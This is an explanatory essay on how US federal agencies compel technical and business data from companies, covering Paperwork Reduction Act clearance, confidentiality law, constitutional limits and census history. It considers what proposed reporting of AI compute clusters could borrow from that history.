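# How the US Government Compels Technical Data from Private Companies, and What Compute Reporting Could Borrow

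## What a compulsory federal data collection consists of

US government agencies collect large amounts of information from private companies, often through compulsory collections, which are sets of questions that companies must answer by law or face a penalty. The company or person who must answer is called the respondent. Factories report what they make and how many people they employ, energy producers report output and costs, and internet providers report where their networks run.

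Officials seek these facts from companies because only the companies have them, and companies have decent reasons to keep them private. Anderson and Seltzer's *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (2009) traces this concern to government statisticians of the late nineteenth century, who thought businesses would answer fully only if they were sure that their forms would never reach regulators, tax authorities, congressional investigators, reporters or competitors. Answering also takes time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024), the public spent 10.34 billion hours on federal paperwork in fiscal year 2022, though that total includes tax forms and benefit applications as well as business reports.

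The same problem now arises with compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Under most proposals for compute reporting, companies would tell the government about their largest computing clusters (groups of linked machines that can work on one task) and sometimes about their largest training runs. Supporters argue that the compute behind a system roughly indicates what it can do, and that officials otherwise know only what companies choose to announce. Companies have much the same worries about regulators, rivals and cost as they do with other data collections.

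### The parts of a collection

A compulsory collection starts with a statute, because agencies can make companies answer questions only if Congress has given them that power. The collection also needs a defined set of respondents, which may be a list of named companies, a whole industry, or every firm above a reporting threshold, the size at which the duty to report begins. A penalty for not answering distinguishes it from a voluntary survey, and a confidentiality rule sets who may see the answers and how they may use them. Finally, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, must approve the questions, a step called clearance.

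A financial questionnaire from the 1970s had most of this in place. Congress ordered it in the 1977 act that created the Department of Energy. OMB approved the form on October 10, 1978, and ten days later the department's Energy Information Administration sent it to 27 energy companies, with a statement of which other agencies might see their figures. Eight companies sued anyway, according to the district court's opinion in *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (Stapleton, 1979). They believed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had shaped the questions for use in antitrust cases.

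That suspicion depends on the difference between statistical and regulatory use. Statistical use means the agency uses answers only to produce totals, averages and analyses that identify no respondent. Regulatory use means officials use a respondent's own answers to make decisions about it, such as enforcement, taxation or licensing. The manufacturing census of 1910 is an example of statistical use. In a 1909 law, Congress restricted factory returns to statistical purposes, forbade the Census Office to publish figures that would identify an establishment, and let only sworn employees look at individual reports. A corporate tax return is an example of regulatory use, since the Internal Revenue Service uses it to decide what that company owes.

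In both cases the agency holds data that identify the respondent, because statisticians need names and addresses to check the returns. Confidentiality therefore depends on rules about how the data are used, and officials elsewhere in government keep asking for exceptions. Anderson and Seltzer quote a 1922 letter in which the census director, William Steuart, admitted that his bureau regularly gave the tax authorities children's ages to help them enforce a tax on employers of child labor. Those ages came from the population census, which the 1909 wording did not cover. Since 2002 the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, or CIPSEA, has let agencies pledge that data will be used only for statistical purposes.

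The government could add a company's count of AI chips to a national total, or use it to decide whether to inspect the company. The form might look the same in both cases, but the company's lawyers would read it quite differently.

A collection counts as durable if it has survived changes of administration, has survived legal challenge, and still gets usable answers. A collection that companies answer late or with guesses does not count as durable, even if it has been in force for decades and its legal basis is secure.

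### Clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act

The Federal Reports Act of 1942 gave the budget office power to block duplicate or unnecessary questionnaires. The Paperwork Reduction Act replaced it in 1980 and created the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that reviews the forms. Congress rewrote the act in 1995. The detailed procedure is in OMB's regulations, *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (eCFR, 1995).

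An agency begins with an internal review, in which staff write down why they need the information, how they will use it, and how much burden collecting it will impose. The rules require the burden estimate to be specific and "objectively supported." Burden covers the time, effort and money that respondents spend, including on reading instructions, searching records, training people and installing systems. Agencies usually express it in hours, multiplying the number of respondents by the number of reports each files per year and the hours each report takes. If forty cluster operators each spent 60 hours on a form twice a year, the estimate would be 4,800 hours. The agency may leave out work that companies would do anyway, such as keeping ordinary business records, if it can show that the work is usual and customary. This exclusion could matter a good deal for compute reporting, since data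 center operators presumably already know how many chips they have.

The agency then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and gives the public 60 days to comment. Commenters may argue that the agency does not need the information, that its burden estimate is wrong, or that the questions are unclear. After considering the comments, the agency sends the form to OMB and publishes a second notice, which gives the public 30 days to comment directly to OMB. OMB has 60 days from then to approve the collection, order changes or disapprove it. If OMB does not decide in time, the agency can demand a temporary approval of up to one year. If the questions are part of a proposed regulation, one 60-day comment period covers both the regulation and the form. An agency may also ask for emergency clearance, which skips the comment periods.

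OMB's approval comes with a control number, which the agency must print on the form. Approval lasts at most three years, after which the agency goes through the process again, so a compulsory collection comes up for review at least once in every presidential term. The National Law Review's *OMB Extends Section 503 Data Collection Amid Pending Regulatory Changes* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OMB renewed a disability self-identification form for federal contractors without changes through July 2029, even though the agency behind the form had proposed to scrap it.

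OMB also applies default limits, and an agency that wants an exception must show a statutory requirement or other substantial need. OMB will not normally approve a form that companies must file more than once a quarter or answer less than 30 days after receiving it. Nor will it approve a promise of confidentiality that has no basis in a statute or regulation. An agency that asks for trade secrets must show that it has procedures to protect them. Most of these limits would affect compute reporting. Clusters grow quickly, so quarterly figures could go out of date, and nearly every interesting answer would be a business secret.

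If OMB disapproves a collection, an ordinary executive agency such as the Department of Commerce cannot conduct it. Independent regulatory agencies run by commissioners can override OMB by majority vote. Congress can also limit OMB's discretion, because OMB treats any collection that a statute specifically mandates as necessary and reviews only the choices the statute leaves to the agency.

The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argued in an April 2025 paper that the public comment stage mostly wastes time. It cited a finding by Congress's audit office that about 7 percent of 60-day notices in a 2004 sample drew any comment, and a 2012 study by Stuart Shapiro that put the figure at 8.7 percent. According to the paper, the average collection takes nine months to go from a finished draft to approval, and some agencies give up on questions they would have liked to ask. The Center has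 a much better opinion of OIRA's own review, which has caught duplicate forms at different agencies, though it thinks only a small share of collections benefit. A new form for large AI companies would likely be one of the few that attract substantive comments, because the respondents would have lawyers reading the Federal Register.

The act also gives respondents a complete defense, which they can raise at any point before the agency or in court. Under 44 U.S.C. § 3512, nobody can be penalized for ignoring a collection that lacks a valid control number, or one that fails to tell respondents they need not answer a collection without such a number.

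The defense has hardly ever worked. The Administrative Conference of the United States, in *Paperwork Reduction Act*, could find only two cases in which it succeeded, *United States v. Smith* (1989) and *United States v. Hatch* (1990). Both involved people who mined on Forest Service land without filing a plan of operations, under a requirement that had no valid number. One reason the defense usually fails is that it does not help when a statute itself imposes the duty. OMB's regulations give the duty to file a tax return as an example, and several appeals courts have agreed. So if Congress writes that every operator above a certain size shall report its capacity each year, a missing number should not excuse a refusal. But if Congress writes only that the Secretary may require reports, the duty comes from the agency's form, and the agency could be unable to enforce its questions if clearance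 lapses.

### The ten-person rule

These requirements apply only when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more persons, including companies, within twelve months. The ten-person threshold comes from the 1942 act and applies to voluntary as well as compulsory questions. An agency can send the same questions to nine companies without publishing a notice or asking OMB.

The ten-person threshold hardly matters for most industries. It might for AI, because few companies train the largest models and an official could save time by questioning only nine of them. Under OMB's regulations, however, questions addressed to "all or a substantial majority of an industry" are presumed to involve ten or more persons, whatever the actual count. Any reporting duty in a rule of general applicability is "deemed" to do so, which leaves less room for argument than "presumed." Separately incorporated subsidiaries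 also count toward the ten if the agency can reasonably expect the parent company to pass the questions on to them. A respondent's employees, and contractors it hires to fill in the form, do not count.

The definitions in the regulations do not specify what counts as an industry or how large a majority must be to be substantial. Nine developers may be nearly everyone who trains the largest AI models but a tiny part of the software business, so whether they are a substantial majority depends on how the industry is defined. An agency that relied on the nine-letter route would risk a dispute over that definition, and if it lost, the companies could raise the public protection defense.

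An agency also gains little by calling the questionnaire an investigation. The act exempts investigations of specific companies only after the agency has opened a case file on a particular party, and a general inquiry into an industry stays under the ordinary rules. Separate exemptions cover intelligence activities and antitrust demands made under certain statutes.

### Who may see the answers

Individual statutes often have their own confidentiality terms. Two general laws also apply to nearly every federal record, and a company reading a new form will look at both.

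The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business information they receive through their work "to any extent not authorized by law." The protected information listed in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021) includes trade secrets, processes, operations, "style of work," apparatus, confidential statistical data, and the amount or source of income, profits and losses. A list of the machines in a data center would very probably fall under one of these categories. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses their job.

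The phrase about authorization weakens the act, since Congress can authorize disclosure in any later statute. It is also unclear how far the act restricts agencies from sharing data with each other. Stapleton observed that, read literally, it prohibits unauthorized disclosure within the government too. But Attorneys General had issued several opinions to the contrary, largely on practical grounds, though by 1979 no court appeared to have ruled that transfers between agencies fell outside the act. A company that worries more about the antitrust division seeing its data than about newspapers publishing it would want a firmer rule.

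The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), however, requires federal agencies to release their records to anyone who asks, unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemptions 3 and 4 matter most for reports that companies submit.

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. That statute must either leave the agency no discretion to release the material, or set particular criteria for withholding or name particular types of matter to be withheld. A statute enacted since 2009 must also cite exemption 3 by its paragraph number in FOIA, or the exemption does not apply. Where it does apply, it is the stronger protection for companies, because it depends on the wording of a statute and requires no proof about the particular business.

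Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that a company gives the government. For decades, courts asked whether release would cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position, until the Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores took in through food stamps, now called SNAP. FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) recounts that the trial court ordered release because, although it would probably do the stores some commercial harm, the evidence did not show the harm to be "substantial." The department did not appeal, but a grocers' trade association did, and it lost in the Eighth Circuit before winning in the Supreme Court.

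The Court ruled 6–3, in an opinion by Justice Gorsuch (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*). It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Stores did not publish these figures, and the government had long promised to keep them private (Justia, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, 2019). Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would still have required genuine harm to the owner.

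The words "at least" leave open whether information still qualifies as confidential when the agency has not promised to keep it secret. The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) includes those words in its summary of the holding, and the Court did not decide the question. An agency that wants to keep reports secret therefore has good reason to print the promise on the form. Companies also have to act consistently, since a developer that announces the size of its new cluster in a press release will struggle to claim afterwards that the number is confidential.

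These exemptions apply to requests from the public. FOIA gives an agency no ground for refusing Congress.

### Constitutional limits

A company that cannot defeat a form on procedural grounds may turn to the Constitution, but for ordinary business questions this has been difficult since *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had won an order against salt producers over their pricing, and it then demanded reports showing how they were complying. The companies called this a fishing expedition and invoked the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court sided with the FTC, holding that a demand for information is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency does not need to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

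The justices acknowledged that an inquiry could go too far if it were so sweeping and so unrelated to its subject. A form that asks operators above a stated size how many AI chips they run, under a statute that lets the agency ask, should pass easily, but a demand for "all documents concerning AI" might not. The hardest condition to meet is probably the agency's authority, where the dispute is over what Congress wrote.

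*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) concerned what the government may do with data it has compelled companies to submit. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register their products, and the law let the agency publish some of the data and use it in judging rivals' applications. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but its ruling depended on when the data was submitted. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, so disclosure or use beyond its terms could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted before the guarantee or after Congress changed the terms in 1978. Where it did have a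 claim, it could seek compensation but not an injunction to stop the EPA.

People usually conclude that the government should settle the confidentiality terms before the first report arrives and not loosen them afterwards for data it already holds. The Court reasoned that Monsanto had accepted the later terms in exchange for the right to sell pesticides. A company that must report because it owns a large cluster, however, gets no license in return, so the government would have a harder time arguing that the company had accepted disclosure in exchange for a benefit. The company's objection would be strongest against publication, since a trade secret is worth nothing to its owner once everyone can read it.

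The newer objection comes from the First Amendment. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state's Attorney General the names and addresses of their major donors. The demand had to be substantially related to a sufficiently important state interest and narrowly tailored to it. California failed the second requirement because it collected donor lists from tens of thousands of charities every year and hardly ever used them to start an investigation. The state had said it would keep the lists confidential, but the Court held that such a demand can deter people from associating even if the public never sees the lists.

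Opponents of compute reporting can use parts of *Bonta*, especially the idea that a government should not collect from everybody what it needs from a few. But the case rested on freedom of association, and the harm was that donors might face threats or stop giving. A count of processors does not reveal anyone's membership in a group. The objection would be stronger if companies had to name their customers or give opinions on the dangers of their own products. Extending *Bonta* to ordinary figures about equipment would cast doubt on the legality of many existing business reporting requirements, and courts seem unlikely to want that.

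The law treats a report that goes only to the government differently from one that the public can read, even if both contain the same numbers. Both need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which the 1995 amendments extended to rules that make companies disclose facts to the public or to third parties. But the constitutional objections are weaker against a report that only the government sees. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the objection to disclosure to the Commission, but declined to rule on disclosure to the public until the Commission had decided what to publish.

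Private reports also have drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check the figures or see whether the agency uses them, and respondents have to trust the agency's security. California's charities had reason to doubt that security after they found nearly 2,000 of the confidential donor forms, which the state had mistakenly posted on the Attorney General's public website.

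## Census questions to businesses since 1880

Census officials were promising secrecy to manufacturers by 1880, but the law did not protect every copy of a company's answers until 1962. In between, they lost several disputes with other parts of the government, and Congress made some of today's most important rules for business surveys in response to those losses.

### From Walker's denial to the 1929 act

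In 1880 there were few federal regulators, and businesses worried more about newspapers and credit agencies. An 1879 law required census takers to swear not to disclose what was in their schedules, but a rumor spread that the Census Office was connected with the Bradstreet agency, which sold credit reports on companies. Anderson and Seltzer report that the superintendent, Francis Amasa Walker, called this a "ridiculous slander" and told the public that no commercial agency would see a single figure from any manufacturer's return. The law gave his promise little support. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982) that New York City had obtained data from the 1890 census to challenge its population count, and that an 1899 law still let the census director authorize disclosures.

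In 1903 the Census Bureau moved into the new Department of Commerce and Labor, which also housed the Bureau of Corporations. That bureau investigated large interstate companies while President Theodore Roosevelt was breaking up trusts, and its officials wanted to read manufacturers' census returns. The secretary of the department ordered the census director to let them. The director refused because the Census Bureau had collected the returns under a pledge of secrecy, and the dispute went to the cabinet, which sided with the director. This account comes from the statistician Walter Willcox, who told it in 1914 and added "unless my memory or my information is at fault," so some details may be wrong.

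The director had won, but he had relied on a pledge when he disobeyed his superior. Congress put the pledge into law in section 25 of the 1909 census act, which limited factory returns to statistical use. President Taft went further in his proclamation for the 1910 census, telling everyone, including individuals, that the census had nothing to do with taxes, the army, jury service or law enforcement, and that answering could not harm anyone.

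Section 25 protected a factory's production figures but not individuals' answers about themselves, such as their age. During the First World War, officials in the Wilson administration argued that a proclamation was not law, and the government used people's answers to the 1910 census to investigate and prosecute men who had not registered for the draft.

Members of Congress could be just as demanding. In the 1920s a committee reportedly asked Ethelbert Stewart, the commissioner of labor statistics, for figures on individual car makers. He refused, and when the chairman threatened to subpoena the records, Stewart answered, "You do, and I'll burn them first." (A later official at his agency passed this on, so it may have improved in the telling.)

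Congress extended the protection to individuals in 1929. The new act covered everything the Census Bureau collected and removed the director's discretion to release data. The following year, the Attorney General backed the Census Bureau's refusal to give the Labor Department's Women's Bureau a list of women living in Rochester, New York, with their addresses and occupations.

### The wartime breach

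The 1929 rule lasted thirteen years. In the fall of 1939 FBI officials proposed a bill to let the FBI and military intelligence read individual census returns. The Commerce Department and the Census Bureau objected strongly, and with the 1940 census approaching, President Franklin Roosevelt agreed not to have it introduced. After the 1940 election his administration forced out William Lane Austin, the census director who had led the opposition. His successor, J. C. Capt, revived the idea within days of being confirmed. A bill passed the Senate in August 1941 but stalled in the House, where the Census Committee was suspicious of it. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Capt suggested adding the provision to the Second War Powers bill, which Congress passed in late March 1942.

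Section 1402 of that act let the Secretary of Commerce give any record in the department's possession to any agency whose head asked for it in writing, "for use in connection with the conduct of the war." It overrode any conflicting law and covered records the department already held as well as new ones. Congress therefore changed the terms of the 1929 rule after companies had answered the 1939 manufacturing census under it. An executive order of May 9, 1942 required agencies requesting statistical information to also send a copy of the request to the Division of Statistical Standards at the Bureau of the Budget, the predecessor of OMB.

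Anderson and Seltzer documented nine requests for business data between August 1942 and November 1945. Five were for mailing lists. The Treasury, for instance, wanted the addresses of clothing, shoe and furniture stores to send them war bond posters. The other four were for industrial information, mostly the output of particular plants, such as the amounts of certain chemicals they made. The Commerce Department granted eight of the nine requests. It hesitated only over one from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which wanted figures on superphosphate, a fertilizer. A trade association had gathered much of that data privately, and the department feared complaints from the industry, so the Authority withdrew its request.

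The Commerce Department acted quickly. The chairman of the War Production Board wrote on August 17, 1942, and a Commerce official forwarded the letter to Capt "for appropriate action" the next day. The department did not formally agree until August 21. Lists for the Treasury were on their way before its Secretary had signed the request that the executive order required.

Nine is certainly too low a count. On August 14, 1942, Stuart Rice, who ran the Division of Statistical Standards, wrote to remind three agencies that they should have been sending him copies. He listed 26 requests by the War Production Board, four by the Office of Price Administration and one by the Tariff Commission, a total of 31 in the 96 days since the executive order. At that rate, there would have been about 600 over the five years that section 1402 was in force. However, the first summer of American participation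 in the war may have been unusually busy, and a request does not prove that the data was shared.

The total number of episodes is uncertain. The nine known ones come from the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, which the two historians think are incomplete, and they found no matching papers in the Census Bureau's archived records. Once the arrangement became routine, agencies seem to have contacted census officials directly, which left nothing in the clerk's files. The historians did not trace what happened to the business data after agencies received it, so they make no claim about how those agencies used it.

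Businesses appear to have accepted all this because the disclosures mostly served war planning and procurement, not enforcement against the companies. Their acceptance is weak evidence of goodwill, though. Bruce Fleming, an executive at a maker of electric heating equipment, wrote to the budget director in November 1942 that many businessmen had "grave doubt" about how confidentially agencies handled their reports. They suspected that financial reports sent to the Treasury reached the Labor Department.

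Congress let section 1402 lapse at the end of March 1947, and the 1929 standard applied again. When the Munitions Board asked for manufacturing returns later that year, the agencies agreed that the Bureau would release them only after getting waivers from the firms concerned.

Officials soon forgot the wartime disclosures. In 1958 a senior statistical official at the Bureau of the Budget wrote that he knew of no earlier case of law enforcement agencies receiving confidential data of this sort. In 1975 the OMB official responsible for statistical policy told a meeting of statisticians that he knew of no breach of a confidentiality pledge by federal statisticians.

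### Data sharing under the Federal Reports Act

Fleming had written in support of the bill that became the Federal Reports Act of December 1942. The act set controls on new forms and let agencies share answers they had already collected. Section 3(e) authorized the budget director to require one agency to share information with another. Under section 4(a), employees who received confidential data faced the same penalties for leaking it as those who had collected it.

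Section 4(b) set out when an agency could release what a company had told it. Any one of four conditions was enough:

- the agency released only totals or summaries;
- nobody had declared the information confidential when the agency collected it;
- the respondent consented;
- the receiving agency had authority to collect the information itself, backed by criminal penalties for refusing.

Officials disagreed for years about the fourth condition. Statistical officials thought it let two statistical agencies share an answer if both had the power to ask the question. Lawyers at the FTC and in the Justice Department's antitrust division thought it covered them too, because they could subpoena company documents and a company that defies a subpoena faces punishment.

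Clem Linnenberg, an official in Rice's division, wrote a long memorandum against the second reading in 1945, when the Justice Department was asking for data on individual oil companies. He argued that the department had no collecting power of the required kind. It could only recommend that a grand jury ask a court for a subpoena, and a grand jury is an arm of the court. This seems to me a fair reading of the text, but Linnenberg saw that winning the point would not help much, because nothing in the act let the Bureau of the Budget stop another agency from handing data over. The only threat he could suggest was to withdraw approval of that agency's forms in future, and he thought it a weak one.

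The dispute peaked over gasoline. The Bureau of Mines, part of the Interior Department, collected oil statistics on voluntary forms. Companies could tick a box on each form if they did not want their figures disclosed, and the Bureau promised to share those figures only with defense agencies. Gasoline prices rose sharply after the Suez crisis of 1956. The Justice Department was investigating the oil companies for price fixing, and in February 1957 Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked Interior for all of its petroleum files.

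The director of the Bureau of Mines, Marling Ankeny, warned that companies would stop answering if they concluded that the promise did not bind the Justice Department. Interior refused Brownell's first request, then agreed to a second in September 1957. In April 1958 Justice asked for copies of individual companies' returns, and in May a grand jury indicted 29 oil companies. The Bureau of the Budget spent that fall trying to stop the transfer and gave up in November. One of its officials, Peyton Stapp, wrote that "the fewer people who know about this Interior case the better," because the news would damage every other statistical survey.

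The prosecution failed anyway when the judge acquitted the companies in February 1960, as soon as the government had finished presenting its case. Anderson and Seltzer have no evidence that the fight over the Bureau's data played any part in the trial, so the government apparently gained very little by breaking a promise to an entire industry.

### The St. Regis case

Section 4(b) did not work on census returns, because the census law, Title 13 of the U.S. Code, protected them specifically. Edward Goldfield, an assistant director of the Census Bureau in the 1950s, later recalled that FTC staff gave him a list of companies and asked for their manufacturing returns. He refused and suggested they copy the census form, put the FTC's name on it and send it out. They told him this would not work, because companies had probably filled in the census form honestly due to the guarantee of secrecy and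 would be more guarded with the FTC.

Goldfield was speaking in 1991 and was not neutral. But if he remembered correctly, the officials who wanted to get around the secrecy believed it had produced better answers.

The FTC then found another way to get companies' census answers. The Bureau sent each company a spare form for keeping a copy of what it had reported. The FTC could not get the original from the Bureau, but it could demand the copy from the company.

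The FTC was investigating the St. Regis Paper Company's purchases of other firms. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the FTC asked the company in September 1956 to provide information voluntarily. A year later it had received little and served a subpoena, which the company obeyed. In June 1958 the FTC asked for more, and over the next six months of letters St. Regis produced two documents. The FTC opened a formal investigation in January 1959 and issued six orders for "special reports," followed by three more in June. Some of the items it demanded were file copies of census reports. The government sued in September 1959, seeking a court order and a penalty of $100 for each day of default.

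St. Regis had considerable support for withholding its census copies from the FTC. The Census Bureau had marked the form "Confidential" and printed on it that the report "cannot be used for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation." On the spare, it had printed "Keep this copy for your files." President Hoover had proclaimed in 1929 that the census had nothing to do with enforcing any law. One federal appeals court had already accepted the argument in *FTC v. Dilger* (1960), a case about Beatrice Foods, and held that the United States "has given its word and should be permitted to keep it." Even the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, concluded that the FTC should not get the copies.

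The Court ruled for the FTC anyway, by six votes to three. Justice Clark's opinion relied on section 9 of the Census Act, which repeated the 1909 limits on using, publishing and examining returns but imposed them only on the Secretary of Commerce and the department's officers and employees. Clark concluded that the section did not make the information itself secret, and that neither a line printed on a form nor a presidential proclamation could extend the statute.

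Clark compared the copies to tax returns, which the tax authorities must keep confidential but litigants can still obtain from the taxpayer. He pointed out that Congress knew how to keep a report out of court, as it had done with some accident reports by railroads and trucking companies. And since the Census Act left other agencies' powers intact, the FTC could have ordered St. Regis to supply the same figures from its ordinary records, so taking the file copy only gave the agency those figures in a form already prepared.

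Clark's private papers suggest that he cared more about the company's conduct than about census confidentiality. He spent seven pages of an eight-page memorandum to his colleagues on the company's stalling and the fines, and the last page on confidentiality. Chief Justice Warren replied that he was undecided about the copies but did not think the question very important, since a company that wanted to thwart the FTC could destroy them.

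The form promised that reports could not be used for taxation, investigation or regulation. Justice Black, in a dissent joined by Justices Whittaker and Stewart, argued that a reader would have understood this promise to cover the agencies that do those things. The Census Bureau does none of them, so a promise that bound only the Bureau would be nearly meaningless. Black accused the majority of letting the government avoid keeping its promise through "picayunish haggling."

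He also objected to the penalty. The decision in favor of Beatrice Foods had come only three weeks before the trial court ruled against St. Regis, so he thought the company had a reasonable, good-faith case for refusing. The majority let the fine run from thirty days after the first notice of default until the Court suspended it in February 1961, a total of roughly $57,000.

I think Clark's reading fits the wording of section 9 better, and the Solicitor General conceded that, "literally construed," the section applied only to officials. Black was right about what the companies had been led to believe. The drafters had considered what officials might do with a return, but apparently not what might happen to the carbon copy a company kept.

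### The repair of 1962 and *Baldrige v. Shapiro*

Clark had told his colleagues that Congress could always amend the statute, and within months members had introduced several bills to do so. The testimony is in the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service's *Confidentiality of Census Reports* (1962). The Secretary of Commerce, Luther Hodges, wrote that some companies had destroyed their file copies after the decision. This raised the Bureau's costs, because a company without last year's form finds it harder to report on the same basis this year or to answer questions about what it sent in. The FTC gained nothing either, since it could not obtain copies that had been destroyed.

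The FTC opposed the bills. Its chairman suggested that the Bureau could stop telling companies to keep copies of their reports and instead lend companies their old reports when needed. A loaned copy would remain the Bureau's property, so the FTC could not obtain it. He also argued that most companies found it convenient to give the FTC their census reports.

Representative Emanuel Celler, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had a more fundamental objection. He thought agencies should generally be able to use information in each other's files to enforce the law, and he would rather have repealed the secrecy of the original returns than extended it to the copies. If the Census Bureau held evidence of an antitrust violation, he saw no good reason to keep it from the Justice Department.

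The administration wanted to protect companies' retained copies of their census reports, but little else. The main bill covered copies of "information, reports, and other data," and a company might have argued that this included its ordinary production records. The Bureau of the Budget and the Commerce Department both asked Congress to replace those words with "census reports," and Congress did. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-813* (1962), which President Kennedy signed on October 15, added two sentences to section 9. Within the government, only the Secretary of Commerce, acting under the census law, may require a company to hand over its retained copies. The copies are "immune from legal process," and nobody may use them in any judicial or administrative proceeding without the company's consent.

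The protection covers the document itself, so the FTC can still put the same question to the company under its own authority, and the company has to answer from its records. Walter Ryan, the administration's witness, explained that the two answers may legitimately differ because an estimate that is good enough for a national total may not be good enough for a lawsuit. The FTC cannot demand the company's census answer to challenge the answer it gave the FTC.

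Twenty years later, *Baldrige v. Shapiro* dealt with demands made to the Bureau itself. Essex County, New Jersey, and Denver believed the 1980 census had undercounted them by recording occupied homes as vacant, and they wanted parts of the Bureau's address lists so they could check. Essex County sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Denver asked for the lists through discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence from each other. Both said they would use the lists only to correct the count.

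The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to give the counties and cities the list of empty houses. Sections 8(b) and 9(a) of the Census Act leave officials no discretion to release raw data, so they satisfy exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act. They also create a privilege in civil litigation, so a court cannot order disclosure even to a party that badly needs the information. The counties and cities had argued that the law protected only the identity of respondents, and that a list of empty houses identified nobody. The justices held that the law protected the reported data itself, even when the data would serve a good statistical purpose and local employees would be sworn to secrecy.

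The case was about housing, and the opinion refers to data reported "by or on behalf of individuals." But Section 9 mentions establishments and individuals together, so the same reasoning should cover a factory's return. The justices added that Congress could authorize disclosure whenever it chose. Congress had already done so in 1942, through Section 1402.

### The law today

Section 131 of Title 13 provides for censuses of manufacturing, mining and other businesses, which the Census Bureau takes every five years and now calls the Economic Census. Section 182 allows surveys between censuses. Section 9 restricts the use of answers from both the censuses and the surveys.

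The penalties are in section 224 of the U.S. Code's census title. An owner, official or other person in charge of a business who refuses or neglects to answer faces a fine of up to $500. For a willfully false answer, the maximum is $10,000. Both amounts were already in the 1952 edition of the Code, when a refusal could also bring sixty days in jail and a false answer a year. Congress removed the jail terms in 1976. The maximum fines may be higher than section 224 states, because a general law on criminal fines, 18 U.S.C. § 3571, sets higher ceilings for many federal offenses and section 224 contains no exemption from it. Either way, the fine would hardly trouble a large company. St. Regis faced a penalty of $100 a day, which would have exceeded $500 within a week.

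Those fines do not apply to every survey. The U.S. Code's *Applicability of penal provisions in certain cases* (section 225) sets conditions for fines in surveys taken between censuses. The questions must be of a type the Bureau has used in a full census. The department must first publish a finding, with reasons, that the information serves an essential government function or has significant use for the public or business, and that it is not publicly available elsewhere. A new survey needs at least thirty days' public notice. No fine applies if the Bureau takes the survey more than once a year.

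The last condition explains why, in the list of business surveys that the Bureau gave Congress for 1961, the annual retail report was mandatory while the weekly and monthly retail reports were voluntary. Reports on cotton ginning were mandatory even though the Bureau collected them up to twelve times a season, because the law covered cotton statistics separately.

This is an obstacle to compute reporting. A quarterly survey of data centers under section 182 would be voluntary, and companies could be fined for not answering an annual survey's questions about AI chips only if those questions resembled something in a full census. Congress could get around these limits with a separate provision, as it did for cotton. Section 9 would be a bigger obstacle because it prohibits any regulatory use of the answers.

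### Whether compulsion or secrecy gets the answers

The *St. Regis* decision gives a rough way to separate the effects of secrecy and penalties, because it weakened the secrecy and left the penalties unchanged. Richard Scammon, the census director, told the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service that the Bureau's usual mailing and follow-up had brought answers from only about 75 percent of the large companies for a new monthly report on regional retail sales. Before the decision, he testified, more than 90 percent of very large retailers had generally cooperated. In one recent week his staff had talked to seven large companies that were holding out, and all seven brought up *St. Regis*.

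Scammon's comparison is weaker than it sounds because it set a new survey against older ones that companies were used to, and a regional breakdown may have been more work. Companies that did not want to fill in another form also had a respectable excuse. Scammon was asking Congress for a law, and he admitted that he could not measure exactly how much the decision had contributed.

In the previous three years, the FTC had sent well over a hundred requests that let companies either supply production data afresh or send copies of their census reports. A quick check found no company that had objected to sending the copies, and several that had not kept any got them from the Census Bureau to pass on. These companies were already under inquiry and had to supply the numbers in some form, so their willingness is weak evidence of whether a firm would answer a voluntary survey. It does suggest that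 many businesses had no strong objection to sharing the file copy itself.

Ewan Clague's testimony falls somewhere between the two. He ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which then relied entirely on voluntary answers and, he said, still had a high rate of cooperation. He said some businesses, though not a large proportion, had become hesitant since the decision, but his statistics were "still flowing." He worried about an "ominous minority" and expected refusals to multiply if more cases like *St. Regis* followed.

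So businesses will answer in large numbers without the threat of a fine, at least when they trust the agency and the questions are routine. Compulsion presumably brings in some that wouldn't otherwise answer, but none of this testimony measures how many. Scammon thought that if answers were no longer secret, companies would ignore voluntary surveys and give such hedged and evasive answers to mandatory ones that the figures would be worth little.

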